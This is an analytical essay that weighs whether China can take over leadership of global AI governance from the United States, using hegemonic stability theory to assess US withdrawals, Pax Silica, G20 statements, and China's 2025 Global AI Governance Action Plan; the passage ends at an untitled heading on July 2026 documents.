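# Whether China can take over leadership of global AI governance from the United States

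## What leading AI governance would require of a state

Global AI governance is the set of rules, standards, bodies and shared practices by which states try to steer artificial intelligence (AI) across borders. The field is young. Western governments set up many of its early bodies, which for some years mostly produced declarations of principle. China launched its own programme, the Global AI Governance Initiative, in 2023 and added a thirteen-point Global AI Governance Action Plan in July 2025. On 16 July 2026, governments signed the founding agreement of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in Shanghai. The United States has withdrawn from some of the work it once led.

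Whether China could take over from the United States depends partly on facts about the two countries and partly on how leadership is defined. A state can host a large conference or sell many chips without other states following its lead.

### What there is to lead

No single office or council gives a state leadership of AI governance. *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)* (Guey, Bougault et al., 2026) compares fifteen prominent instruments and institutions, from the European Union's AI Act to the African Union's continental strategy. It builds on an earlier inventory of more than a hundred bodies, which found that they had no hierarchy, were concentrated in Europe and had only a weak division of labour. The leadership a state could hold is therefore better described by function than by institution, and five functions matter here.

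One requirement is writing rules and technical standards. Some rules are legally binding, like the EU's AI Act, while others, like the principles of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), are voluntary. Technical standards set out how to measure or document a property of a system. Companies often adopt them because customers ask for them, even when the law doesn't require it.

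Evaluators test a model by probing it for dangerous abilities and for weaknesses in its safeguards. Testing is the function that bears most directly on frontier risk, the danger of severe harm from the most capable AI systems, through misuse or loss of human control. It requires skilled people, access to the models and a lot of compute (the computing power, mostly from specialised chips, needed to train and run AI models). Testing is closely tied to sharing information on risks and incidents, so that a failure in one country can serve as a warning to others.

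Leadership also involves giving other countries access to the technology itself. A state can offer computing power, and its companies can release open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. It can also pay for capacity building, which means training, equipment, data and advice that help a country develop, use and regulate AI. Governments of the Global South (the usual name in these debates for developing and emerging countries, many of them former colonies) have more reason to care about this function than about any other.

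The hardest function is getting states to comply with their agreements. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) argues that an early lead in AI could speed up the development of still better AI, and so shift the balance of power quickly. Fear of that shift could tempt a rival to strike first or to rush out its own systems. States would then want assurances from one another, for instance that one state's AI programme will not undermine another's nuclear deterrent, but these assurances are worth little unless the other side can check them.

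Economists would sort these functions by who can benefit from them. An international public good is one that all states can use, whether or not they paid for it, and that one state's use does not deplete. A published method for testing models comes close to this. A club good, such as a confidential warning system among allies, is also not depleted by use, but its owners can exclude outsiders. Compute is neither, since a chip that is busy with one country's work is unavailable for another's. In practice, a state pays once to release a model's parameters and cannot take them back, but it must keep paying for any computing time it promises and can stop at any moment.

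Much of the existing supply looks more like club goods. Guey and colleagues found that the bodies which screen members by shared values also tend to emphasize rights and safety. Of the eight Western or like-minded instruments in their set, none got the top score for emphasis on closing the global AI divide, and six got zero. These scores measure what founding texts emphasize, not what anyone has delivered, and the sample is only fifteen hand-picked cases. But the finding fits with the observation in *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that frameworks have multiplied while only a few states take part actively and continuously in the important ones. There is unmet demand, mostly for access.

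### Britain could not, the United States would not

The best-known argument about what happens when nobody supplies international public goods comes from *The World in Depression* (1973), a study of the Great Depression by Charles Kindleberger, an economic historian at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. He concluded that the world economy needed "a stabilizer, one stabilizer". His argument became the root of hegemonic stability theory, which holds that international order is most stable when one dominant state supplies it and bears much of the cost. The reasoning rests on free riding. According to *Hegemonic Stability Theory*, in a world of small and medium-sized countries, each hopes the others will produce the public good, so they produce too little of it.

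Kindleberger named three tasks for a leader: keeping a relatively open market for distress goods (goods that producers cannot sell elsewhere), lending long-term when the world economy turns down, and "discounting in crisis", which means supplying cash against assets that nobody will buy in a panic. Eichengreen and DeLong reproduce the passage in *New preface to Charles Kindleberger, The World in Depression 1929-1939*. A longer list in MDWiki's *Charles P. Kindleberger* adds policing exchange rates and coordinating countries' economic policies.

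Between 1929 and 1933, no country carried out any of the three tasks. The United States passed the Hawley-Smoot tariff in June 1930, over the protests of 1,028 economists, and more than forty countries retaliated. American lending abroad had already dried up during the stock market boom, when high interest rates at home cut off borrowers such as Germany, Australia and Argentina. It recovered for a few months in 1930, then dried up again. In May 1931 a banking crisis broke out in Austria and spread to Germany, Britain, Japan and the United States. *The 1930s and the 1980s* (Kindleberger, 1988) recounts the search for a rescuer. The Bank for International Settlements tried to raise loans for Austria but was new and too small. The Bank of England said Britain was too weak to lend more to Central Europe. The United States and France had the means to help but did not yet recognize responsibilities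 beyond their own borders.

He therefore concluded that "the British couldn't and the United States wouldn't". Either failure would leave Vienna without a loan, but the two had different causes and remedies. More money would have fixed the British failure but not the American one, because the United States already had the money. The distinction is a little less clear than this suggests. Kirkus Reviews, in its 1973 notice of the book, described a Britain that also chose to turn away from its world role, towards the Commonwealth and the freedom to manage sterling. A weakening leader often loses the will to lead along with the means. Still, one can ask separately whether a state that claims to lead is able to do the job and whether it does so when the job is expensive.

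Scholars dispute how far one dominant state produces stability. *Hegemonic Stability Theories of the International Monetary System* (Eichengreen 1987) illustrates the problem with a small model in which two countries share world output and a common monetary system. A country that devalues its currency gains some output, g, at the other's expense, but the damage to the system costs the world c, and each country bears that cost in proportion to its size. A country with a share s of world output therefore loses s × c, and it devalues if g is larger than that and it expects no retaliation. The other country can devalue in turn and win g back, at a further cost to itself of (1 − s) × c.

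Suppose c is 10 and g is 4. If the two countries are equal in size, each would lose 5 to gain 4, so neither devalues. If one has a fifth of the world and the other four fifths, the small one loses 2 to gain 4, so it devalues. The large one would lose 8 to recover 4, so it does not devalue in response. The dominant country therefore follows the rules but fails to make the other follow them. A small state that attracts AI developers with lax rules would have a similar incentive, since it would gain the investment while most of the added risk fell on others. Size alone is therefore not enough to secure compliance. The leader must either pay others to stay in (Eichengreen's "carrot") or punish them in ways that also do itself some harm (the "stick"). Eichengreen concluded from the historical record that negotiation and collaboration mattered a great deal even when one country was dominant, which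 simple versions of the theory do not explain.

Robert Keohane's *After Hegemony* (1984) goes further in reply to the theory. It argues that hegemony helps to create international regimes, meaning the principles, rules and procedures around which governments' expectations converge, but that regimes are easier to maintain than to create. Once a regime exists, it gives governments information about each other and makes the next agreement easier to reach. Because the work of building it is already done, members keep it even when all of them would prefer something slightly different. Keohane's examples were the monetary and trade organizations that the United States set up after the Second World War and that outlived its dominance. Governments can even build a regime without a hegemon if a severe crisis pushes them, as the oil crisis did when they founded the International Energy Agency. The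 argument gives only moderate reason to expect AI regimes to outlast American leadership. Keohane expected a long lag between a leader's decline and the decay of its regimes because the post-war economic institutions were unusually dense, with working-level officials in constant contact. The AI bodies are only a few years old, and several are little more than a declaration.

Kindleberger and Keohane are probably each right about different functions. Kindleberger wrote that a lender of last resort "may have to move in hours", which a committee cannot do. The closest equivalent in AI is responding to a dangerous incident. Setting technical standards, by contrast, is slow, specialist work that an established body can continue for years after its founder has lost interest.

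### Four tests

In Kindleberger's account, a leader needs material capacity and the willingness to bear costs. Research on leaders and followers adds two more conditions, acceptance by others and credibility. Schirm (2006), in *Leadership in Regional and Global Politics*, examined why rising powers such as Brazil and India often fell short of their aims, and argued that scholars had focused too much on resources and ambition and too little on whether anyone accepted the lead. Acceptance depended partly on the would-be leader's credibility. The table lists the conditions that each claim to leadership has to meet, with costs split into three kinds.

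| Test | A pass | A fail |
|---|---|---|
| Material capacity | The state can perform the function at the necessary scale, even if rivals withhold their help | It depends on an input that a rival can cut off, or it can serve only its own needs |
| Costs: money spent | It pays out funds that other states can use, and keeps paying | It announces sums without a budget, or the "aid" is an ordinary sale |
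| Costs: access given away | Others get models, compute or test results that it could have kept or sold | Access ends where it might help a competitor |
| Costs: limits accepted on itself | It forgoes or delays something its own companies or armed forces wanted, or lets outsiders inspect them | Its rules bind only others, or restate what it already does |
| Followers | Another government changes a law, standard, budget or purchase because of the leader | Governments sign, attend and applaud, and their policies stay as they were |
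| Credibility | It keeps its commitments when breaking them would pay, under rules it cannot waive alone | It withdraws access or reinterprets promises when that suits it |

A state's capacity has to be judged separately for each function, because a country may have excellent engineers for standards committees but too few chips to share. Some functions also require more resources than others. A modest budget can sustain a training programme for officials, but few states have the resources to test the most capable models.

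A leader can give money, give others access to its technology, or accept limits on itself, and these differ in how strongly they show its willingness to lead. Kindleberger took it as well established that a leader carries a disproportionate share of joint expenses because others free-ride, and Schirm adds that it must be able to tolerate some free-riding. Money is the easiest contribution to make and the easiest to exaggerate. Giving away access can be both generous and good business, since a country that builds its services on one supplier's models may later buy that supplier's chips and cloud services. The gift still counts when motives are mixed (the United States had its own reasons for rebuilding Europe after 1945), but it is weaker evidence of willingness. Limits on oneself are the strongest evidence because they bring no customers. They are also necessary for managing frontier risk,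 since the states that build the most capable systems are the ones whose restraint would make a difference.

A government follows a leader when it changes its own policy, which signing a declaration may not require. Keohane distinguishes cooperation, in which governments adjust their behaviour to one another, from harmony, in which each does what it would have done anyway and the results happen to suit everyone. A government that signs a declaration supporting its existing policy is in harmony with the leader but is not yet following it. Schirm's account of world trade talks shows why the difference matters. At Cancún in 2003, Brazil, India, South Africa and China led a group of about twenty developing countries that stayed united against the United States and the European Union. By the Hong Kong meeting in 2005, the group's members were openly disagreeing with one another. Schirm judges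 that their unity at Cancún had rested largely on the vagueness of what they had agreed.

It is hard to prove that one state's leadership caused another state's decision. The best evidence is a new law that borrows the leader's text, a standard that a ministry adopts soon after joint work on it, or a purchase that an official attributes to the partnership. Helms (2025), in *Twenty‐First Century Autocrats and Their Followers*, notes that following implies some freedom to choose whom to follow, so a policy change that a creditor extracts by threat shows power more than leadership. Liefferink, Andersen and colleagues, in *Leaders, Pioneers and Followers in Environmental Governance*, call a state that concentrates on strict policies at home a pioneer and keep the word leader for one that actively tries to attract others. Strict domestic rules on AI would make a country a pioneer in that sense,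 though they may help it to lead later.

A state that willingly bears costs this year may still lack credibility if its partners are unsure what it will do next year. Keohane argued that governments choose whom to make agreements with largely by whether they expect the other side to keep its word, and that a record of broken commitments makes every later agreement harder to get. He added that concern for reputation restrains a government only where others can see what it does, a condition that is hard to meet in AI. Outsiders can easily see whether a promised training centre has opened, but not what a laboratory is training inside a guarded data centre. On frontier risk, a clean public record is therefore not enough, and a state can earn credibility only by letting others check what it is doing.

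Schirm treated his conditions as jointly necessary, so a surplus on one could not make up for a shortfall on another. He proposed this strict rule in a draft about regional powers that could not coerce their neighbours, but it is still sensible here. A country without followers is not leading, however great its capacity, and it will disappoint its admirers if it lacks the means to act.

### Three possible outcomes

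To replace the United States across the field, China would have to pass all four tests, including compliance, in most of the five functions. It would also have to attract followers beyond its existing partners, including states that used to follow Washington. In *After Hegemony Cooperation is Still Possible*, Keohane (2016) looked back on his 1984 argument and described hegemony as the ability to make and enforce the rules. Full replacement means having that ability, and a large membership list would not show that China had it.

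China might instead lead only one group of states or one function. It could, for example, become the main source of models and training for developing countries while others continued to set safety standards and test frontier systems. China would still have to meet all four tests, but within a narrower field. Governments do not have to rely on one power for everything. *Brokerage in the Black Box* (2026) lists three options that seem open to them: alignment with the United States, integration into a China-centred bloc, and non-alignment. It concentrates on the "swing states" that gain influence by standing between the two powers. Such a state might model its laws on Europe's and send its test results to London, following China only in the software it runs.

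It is also possible that nobody leads. In 1973 Kindleberger, thinking of the United States and Europe, foresaw several ways this could happen: two powers could compete for leadership, one could be unable to lead and the other unwilling, or each could hold a veto while neither proposed anything. In 2012 Eichengreen and DeLong were tempted to add China to his list of possible rescuers, but noted that its authorities had so far been reluctant. Governance could continue without a leader. Among the good outcomes, Kindleberger preferred international institutions with real authority, though he thought this perhaps the least likely, and Keohane's argument implies that existing bodies could keep working without a dominant state. They could do so most easily for standards and the exchange of information. Binding limits on the most dangerous systems would be much harder to sustain, because the states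 best placed to break them are also the ones others cannot easily punish.

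## What the United States has given up and what it still does

China can take over leadership of global AI governance only if the United States has given up at least part of it. In 2024 the United States had given up little. The State Department's *US International Cyberspace & Digital Policy Strategy* (2024), published that May, listed building partners' digital and cyber capacity among its areas of action. In it, Secretary of State Antony Blinken offered to work with any country committed to technology that is "open, safe, and secure". President Donald Trump's administration has since dropped much of that programme. But it has also assembled a new coalition, secured agreement from the Group of 20 (G20) major economies on a set of principles, and become directly involved in deciding when American models reach foreign users.

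### Exits and cuts

The tone changed first, at the Paris AI summit in February 2025. Vice President JD Vance made clear there that the American priority was to win the AI race and that worries about safety were a hindrance, according to the summary of his speech in *China's Pivot on Global AI* (Basu, 2026). America's AI Action Plan, which the White House published in July 2025, devoted one of its three pillars to international diplomacy and security, including exports of American AI to allies, export controls and work with partners to align their protective measures. In international governance bodies, however, its aim was to counter "Chinese influence", and Basu objects that this is not an agenda of America's own. American delegates can block a Chinese proposal in a standards committee without offering anything that a third country wants.

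In January 2026 the United States left several international bodies, including the Freedom Online Coalition, which promotes human rights online, and the Global Forum on Cyber Expertise, which works on cyber capacity building. Funding and staff cuts also weakened the State Department's cyber diplomacy and constrained the civil society groups that had used the department's funds to contest Chinese proposals on norms and standards.

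Neither the coalition nor the forum makes rules for AI, so no AI rule lost its sponsor when the United States left them. The exits are more likely to hurt capacity building. An official in a small ministry who wants advice on buying or regulating AI now has fewer American diplomats to ask and fewer meetings where they can be found. Training officials is also one of the cheaper things a leader does, which suggests that the United States is, in Kindleberger's terms, still able to do this work but no longer willing.

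Basu published this account in May 2026 in a Carnegie Endowment series on technology and democracy. Most of the opposing evidence is newer.

### A coalition for supply chains

In December 2025 the State Department launched Pax Silica, a coalition to secure the critical minerals, energy, chips, factories and data centres that AI depends on. The United States, Japan, Israel, Australia, Singapore, South Korea and Britain signed the founding declaration on 12 December, and Qatar and the United Arab Emirates soon followed (Hudson Institute, 2026). The European Commission signed on the EU's behalf on 25 June 2026 (European Commission, *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration*, 2026). ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution* (2026) counts 25 signatories by August 2026. It also counts 35 countries that support a separate AI Opportunity Statement on widening access to AI and encouraging its use.

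NE Global's *U.S. launches "Pax Silica" initiative to unleash AI potential* reports that the State Department presented the launch as American AI diplomacy at its best, "building coalitions, shaping markets, and advancing national interests". *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) mentions two concrete benefits, a "Pax Pass" that speeds related shipments through the Panama Canal and a manufacturing hub under construction in the Philippines. These are mostly club goods, since priority for trusted shippers is valuable only if other shippers have to wait.

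On 15 November 2026 ten members went further and signed the San Francisco Declaration. Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026) reports that they agreed on a common framework for identifying sensitive technology and critical infrastructure, such as ports, energy networks and communications systems. Sensitive technology means technology, including software and know-how, that hostile actors could use for military or economic advantage. The signatories also proposed five working groups and called for stronger enforcement of national policies that protect these assets. The declaration is the closest Pax Silica comes to passing the follower test, because if South Korea or the Emirates tightened its controls to match the framework, it would be changing policy to follow an American lead.

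So far, though, the number of signatures has fallen as the commitments have grown, from 35 on the AI Opportunity Statement to about 25 on the founding declaration and then ten in San Francisco. Part of the drop is because the San Francisco meeting was a State Department retreat for founders, and the ten signatories were the original seven plus Qatar, the Emirates and India. The founding declaration is not binding. Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* lists criticisms that the initiative is non-binding, unfocused and centred on the United States, and that it leaves out Canada and Mexico, but still rates it the best placed of the plurilateral efforts. *EU joining Pax Silica comes at cost of AI independence* (Tao, 2026) cites a Euronews report that France called the initiative an attempt to "colonize Europe", though it appeared in the *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper with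 a clear interest in publicizing that quotation. Some governments belong to both Pax Silica and WAICO, so signing the American text doesn't mean that a country has picked a side.

The United States has been slow to fund the coalition. In March 2026 the State Department said it intended to work with Congress to allocate $250 million in foreign assistance to a Pax Silica Fund. In August it opened an eight-day application window for a cargo-verification system, starting in Panama, with a ceiling of $50 million. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) describes a search of public records that did not establish how much of the fund Congress had appropriated or the department had spent. The public listing for the Panama project showed estimated total funding of $0, though the article cautions that this does not prove the money was missing. Bureaucracy Times is a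 little-known outlet, and an unsuccessful search is weak evidence. But sums announced without a visible budget fail the money test, so for now the fund fails it.

### What the G20 ministers agreed

The United States held the G20 presidency in 2026, and on 2 September the group's innovation ministers issued a joint statement in Chapel Hill, North Carolina. The G20 (2026) statement covers innovation policy, AI in public services, workers' skills, intellectual property, standards and supply chains. The ministers also issued a companion text, the G20's *The Carolina Principles for Emerging Technologies* (2026), in which they say governments should apply existing sector rules where they can, limit new regulation to gaps those rules cannot fill, and count the opportunity cost of adopting a technology late. Jiji Press' *G20 Ministers Call for Curbing AI Development Regulations* describes this as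 a call to refrain from rules that would hinder companies' innovation.

China almost certainly agreed to the innovation statement, although the text names no countries. It was issued in the name of "Ministers of the G20 who assembled in Chapel Hill", which could exclude an absent member. The Washington Examiner's *China built an AI empire for the global south* (2026), an opinion piece friendly to the administration, lists China's representatives among those who issued the statement by consensus. MLex's *G20 members agree to innovation statement, split with China on global trade* (2026) supports this indirectly. It reports that China accepted only part of a separate statement by finance ministers, because of passages on trade imbalances and debt, and mentions no such objection to the innovation statement.

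This was a diplomatic success for the United States, which got a text issued jointly by the ministers, including China's. A year earlier, under South Africa's presidency, the G20's AI task force had ended with only a *Chair's Statement* (2025), which a host issues on its own authority to sum up a meeting.

It is less clear that China followed the United States. The ministers called on members to "preserve national sovereignty in the governance of emerging technologies", which is close to what Beijing has argued for years. Keohane called this kind of agreement harmony, and it does not make China a follower. Other passages are closer to American positions. The ministers affirmed that consumers will choose among AI models "through free market competition", and they listed involuntary technology transfer and unnecessary data localization among the barriers to examine. But they promised only to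 "identify and address" such barriers while respecting each member's laws, so China can keep its data rules and the EU can keep its AI Act without breaking that promise.

The two texts also barely address frontier risk. The ministers encouraged better "measurement science" for AI and often referred to "secure and trustworthy" systems, but they did not mention loss of control or propose a common way of testing the most capable models. The United States used its year as chair to secure agreement that each state should govern AI for itself, and lightly. Securing that agreement counts as leadership in writing rules, even though the agreement favors having fewer of them.

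### Safety by agreement with American companies

The United States still works on frontier AI risk, mostly at home. In May 2026 Google, Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI agreed to let the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation examine new models before release. According to the Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* (2026), the centre looks at cybersecurity, misuse and wider national security concerns. Few other governments could match this access, because most of the companies that build the strongest models are American.

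On 29 September Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI in general). Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026) describes voluntary commitments on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* noted that the White House was considering whether to make them binding. Deadlines followed in December. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post, and Stan's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (2026) report that the companies must hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the January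 timetable includes reviews by their boards.

If the companies keep to these dates, the United States will have placed some limits on its own industry, the kind of sacrifice that best shows whether a state is willing to lead. The limits are weak, since the companies volunteered for them and no auditor has yet reported. Foreign governments are not parties to the Accord. People in Brazil or Kenya who use these models would benefit from a good audit, but the Accord gives their governments no way to request one.

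Other governments have begun to organize without Washington. On 9 November 2026 nine of them signed a declaration in Paris: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and Britain. Neither the United States nor China signed, although nine companies did, including the American firms Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI. The *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026) commits the signatories to a common framework for evaluating frontier models, to publishing the non-sensitive findings in a standard format and to sharing warnings of serious incidents. The developers that signed also promise mechanisms to shut down models within their control, including during training. The American government still has some part in such work as a member of the G7. CADE's *G7 ministers back AI openness, synthetic content detection* reports that the group's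 ministers reaffirmed their support for the Hiroshima AI Process, a voluntary scheme under which developers report how they handle risks.

### Nineteen days in June

On 2 June 2026, Trump signed an executive order calling for a "voluntary framework" that would give the government access to the most capable models up to 30 days before their release. The order said explicitly that it did not create a licensing requirement. Ten days later, the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models by using export controls, the same legal tool the United States uses to keep advanced chips from China. Anthropic restored the models on 1 July. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, describes these events in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026). The article also reports that OpenAI limited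 the first release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request, and concludes that the United States now has a licensing system in practice.

Politico, quoted by Zweifel-Keegan, said the June order made Anthropic "cut off foreign access to its latest models". For other states, that loss of access is what matters, and being an ally would not obviously have helped. A health ministry that had built a service on one of those models would have had to use an older model or another supplier for nineteen days, with no way of knowing at the start how long that would last.

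The suspension also overlapped with the administration's campaign to sell American AI. On 25 June, Combs (2026) reported in *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* that 35 countries had signed the statement on AI opportunity, endorsing wider access to AI while two leading American models were off the market. The Commerce Department was also running an AI Exports Program, which offers companies financing, advocacy and help with licences for selling American AI abroad. Seventy-eight companies had applied by July, but executives told Politico that the Anthropic order had unnerved them and might undercut the programme's pitch to foreign buyers.

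This evidence is limited because the executives were unnamed, sell the products in question and want fewer controls. They report the reaction they expect from customers. A foreign government moving a contract elsewhere because of the June order would be much stronger evidence. The suspension did not deter the thirty-five governments that signed during it, although signing required little of them.

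The Commerce Department's action can also be defended. If the two models were dangerous, a responsible leader would hold them back, and the order hurt an American company at least as much as its customers. The June withdrawal could even count in the government's favour on the test of willingness to bear costs. The problem is credibility, because outsiders cannot see the government's reasons. The framework for early access is confidential. The *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), asked Trump on 9 September to publish it, and The Information reported in early November that the administration was still refusing to release information about it.

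A foreign ministry therefore cannot tell a safety measure from a bargaining move, or guess what would trigger the next one. Keohane's argument implies that, under such secrecy, concern for its reputation does little to restrain the American government. If the United States published its criteria or guaranteed existing foreign customers a period of notice, it would keep nearly all of its power, and depending on it would be much less alarming.

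### Has Washington left, or changed what it offers?

The United States still joins other governments in some common texts. Despite the January exits and its absence from the Paris Declaration, it took part in the G20 statement and the June statement on AI opportunity. MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* describes the June statement as a declaration on regulatory policy.

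The evidence of 2026 is easier to explain if Washington has exchanged leadership through rules for leadership through the supply and control of technology. Its officials talk this way too. According to Basu, the White House adviser Sriram Krishnan said at the New Delhi summit in February 2026, "We want to make sure the world uses the American AI stack", meaning everything from the chips up. A state that leads this way gains influence because others use its technology and help to guard it. Pax Silica, the exports programme and the June controls all fit this approach, which requires little of what the United States gave up through its exits.

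The United States has only partly replaced leadership by rules with leadership by supply, since American officials still promote norms that favour light regulation. The shift has also made American leadership more fragile. As Keohane argued, an agreed rule can outlast its sponsor's interest in it, but a single order from a US department can end access to a model on an American company's servers. Leading by supply therefore requires more credibility than leading by rules did, and the United States reduced its own credibility in June.

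This leaves China room to lead, but more in some areas than in others. It has the most room in capacity building for poorer countries, where the United States has cut staff and left forums and where Pax Silica's money goes mainly to minerals, factories and shipping. No great power leads intergovernmental cooperation on testing frontier models either, though the Paris signatories have started to fill that gap themselves. In chips, frontier models and supply chains, the United States is still an active supplier, and China would have to win customers from it. A later US administration may also take back some of the room left to China. It could rejoin the Freedom Online Coalition within weeks, although rebuilding a diplomatic staff would take years.

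## The 2025 Global AI Governance Action Plan

China began writing its AI governance programme while the United States was still active in the field. On 18 October 2023, President Xi Jinping announced the Global AI Governance Initiative at the third Belt and Road Forum, a meeting of countries that take part in China's overseas infrastructure programme. In a short list of principles, *Global AI Governance Initiative* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2023), the government claimed that all countries have an equal right to develop and use AI, whatever their size or social system, and opposed "exclusive groups" that hold others back. According to the state newspaper Global Times (2025), China followed this in September 2024 with a capacity-building plan that covered infrastructure, industry, training, data and security.

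The Action Plan came out on 26 July 2025 at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai, where Premier Li Qiang also proposed the organization that became WAICO. The White House had published America's AI Action Plan three days earlier.

It is unclear who wrote the Chinese plan, but it is safer to treat it as China's own than as a joint document. The official English text, *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2025), names the conference as its publisher and uses "we" throughout without saying who that is. Liang Zheng, a professor of public policy at Tsinghua University in Beijing, wrote in *Solidarity, inclusiveness and a future for all* (2025) that China released the plan jointly with international partners. Liu Dian of Fudan University in Shanghai credited "China and global partners" in *A new paradigm* (2025). Neither names a partner. On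 30 July China's ambassador to the United Nations, Fu Cong, asked the Secretary-General to circulate the plan as a General Assembly document. His letter, *Carta de fecha 30 de julio de 2025 dirigida al Secretario General* (Fu, 2025), carries only his signature and mentions no co-sponsor. The American standards institute ANSI also treated the plan as China's own in *China Announces Action Plan for Global AI Governance* (2025). If other governments had helped to draft the plan, that would have been an early sign that China had followers. Its circulation at the UN does not show such support, because the Assembly does not vote on documents that a member merely asks it to distribute.

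### The thirteen points

The plan opens with six principles: AI for good, respect for national sovereignty, alignment with development goals, safety and controllability, fairness and inclusiveness, and open cooperation. The thirteen points that follow address a wide range of topics.

| Points | Purpose | Most specific proposals |
|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | Spreading the technology | Data centres and clean power, cross-border open-source communities, shared technical documentation |
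| 6–7 | Data and energy | A global platform for sharing data, joint standards for AI's use of energy and water |
| 8 | Standards | Faster work through the existing international standards bodies |
| 9 | Public sector use | Early adoption in health care, education and transport, with regular safety assessments |
| 10 | Safety | Risk tiers, testing, shared information on threats, traceable services |
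| 11 | The UN as main channel | Support for a UN scientific panel and a UN dialogue on AI |
| 12 | Capacity building | Joint laboratories, training, mutual recognition of safety assessments |
| 13 | Many-party governance | Exchanges among companies, think tanks and researchers |

More than a third of the plan's points aim to get AI built and used. Point 4 focuses on the Global South, which needs help in "truly accessing and utilizing AI". Point 5 would open up technology through open-source software, but only for "non-sensitive" resources. The plan does not define "non-sensitive", so presumably each government decides what to hold back.

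The plan uses existing institutions to develop standards. Point 8 names the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, and two organizations made up of national standards bodies, the International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission. It calls for more dialogue among standard-setters and for industry to help speed up technical standards on security, industry and ethics. Liu welcomes this as a way to avoid a race to replace existing systems with new ones. Gaining influence this way also takes little effort, since Chinese engineers can bring proposals to committees whose standards companies already use, though they still have to persuade the other delegations.

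Point 11 makes the UN the "main channel" for AI governance. It ties the plan to the Global Digital Compact, the UN's agreed road map for digital cooperation, and supports the early operation of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel is to supply evidence and the dialogue is to give governments a place to discuss it, so neither would make binding rules. In 2023 China went further by backing discussions within the UN on an international institution to govern AI. The 2025 plan omits that proposal. It was released on the day Li proposed a new organization outside the UN.

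Point 12 of the plan proposes "mutual recognition platforms for safety assessment". At present, a company that sells the same medical AI system in two countries may have to pass two sets of tests for two regulators. Under mutual recognition, the second regulator accepts the first one's result. This saves the company money and lets a country without its own testing laboratory rely on another country's tests. However, a careless assessor in one country can let an unsafe system into all the others. The scheme therefore depends on whose assessments count and who checks the assessors, which the plan does not specify.

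They also put the idea under capacity building rather than safety, as one of several ways to support developing countries. Poorer states could easily end up accepting certificates from China while issuing few that China needs. Even so, a ministry that changed its approval rules to accept Chinese test results would be a follower in the full sense. The other proposals in point 12 are more ordinary: joint laboratories, training, shared datasets, and "matchmaking events" that promote trade by bringing together buyers and sellers of AI.

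### Safety without thresholds

Frontier risk would belong in point 10, which calls for timely risk assessment and "categorized and tiered management", in which the rules depend on the kind of system and the severity of the harm it could do. A regulator might, for example, allow a homework helper onto the market with little paperwork but require months of tests for software that controls a power grid. Point 10 also calls for a testing and evaluation system, shared information on risks and threats, and arrangements for emergencies. If a laboratory found a way to strip the safeguards from a widely used model, for instance, it could warn its counterparts abroad before criminals found the same method. To prevent misuse, point 10 proposes to explore traceability, which would help investigators identify the service that produced an output.

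Point 10 covers some of the same ground as the later Paris Declaration but is looser. It sets no threshold for moving a model into a stricter tier, and it does not specify who runs the tests or who receives a warning. It also does not require a developer to delay or withdraw a model, whatever the test results.

Point 10 does not mention loss of control. The word "controllability" appears twice in the plan, both times in the opening paragraphs, but the plan proposes no measures to achieve it. The word could mean keeping a model under its operators' control, but also keeping a chatbot within what censors allow. The only reference to catastrophic misuse is the general phrase "misuse and abuse", with no mention of biological weapons, large cyberattacks or terrorism.

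Chinese officials used better wording in the 2023 Initiative. It asked developers to "ensure that AI always remains under human control", called for joint work against malicious use by terrorists, extremists and organized criminals, and urged major countries to be prudent with military AI. The 2025 plan omits all three points.

The agenda items cited in China's letters to the UN changed in the same direction. *Letter dated 23 October 2023 from the Permanent Representative of China* (United Nations, 2023), which contained the Initiative, listed items on the biological weapons convention, information security, the criminal use of communications technology and sustainable development. Fu's 2025 letter lists only the follow-up to UN conferences on economic and social matters. The choice of agenda item is partly administrative, and this one suits a plan that Fu presented as follow-up to the Compact,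 but it also fits the plan's text, in which one of the thirteen points covers safety. China may simply have put first what most poorer governments want from AI. A government that carried out the whole plan would still have no agreed procedure for dealing with a model that had escaped its developer's control.

### No sums, no dates, no mention of China

The thirteen points include no funding figures or deadlines, and they don't make any body responsible for the work. In the English version, they use the phrase "we need to" 26 times but never use "we will" or the word "China". Point 12 comes closest to creating a duty, with the words "encourage leading countries in AI to take concrete actions". This non-binding language clearly covers China, but it covers the United States as well.

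Many international texts, including the G20 ministers' statement, are similarly vague, and declarations of principle seldom come with a budget. Vagueness also makes the plan easier for governments to endorse, because they can do so without working out what it would commit them to. Schirm's account of the Cancún coalition suggests that such agreement may be worth little once governments have to settle the details.

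The plan is weak evidence of what China would give up to lead global AI governance, because it commits China to no spending, gives no country access to a particular model or data centre, and places no limits on Chinese laboratories. It is useful as a list against which to check later conduct, such as whether two regulators have started to accept each other's assessments.

### The documents of July 2026

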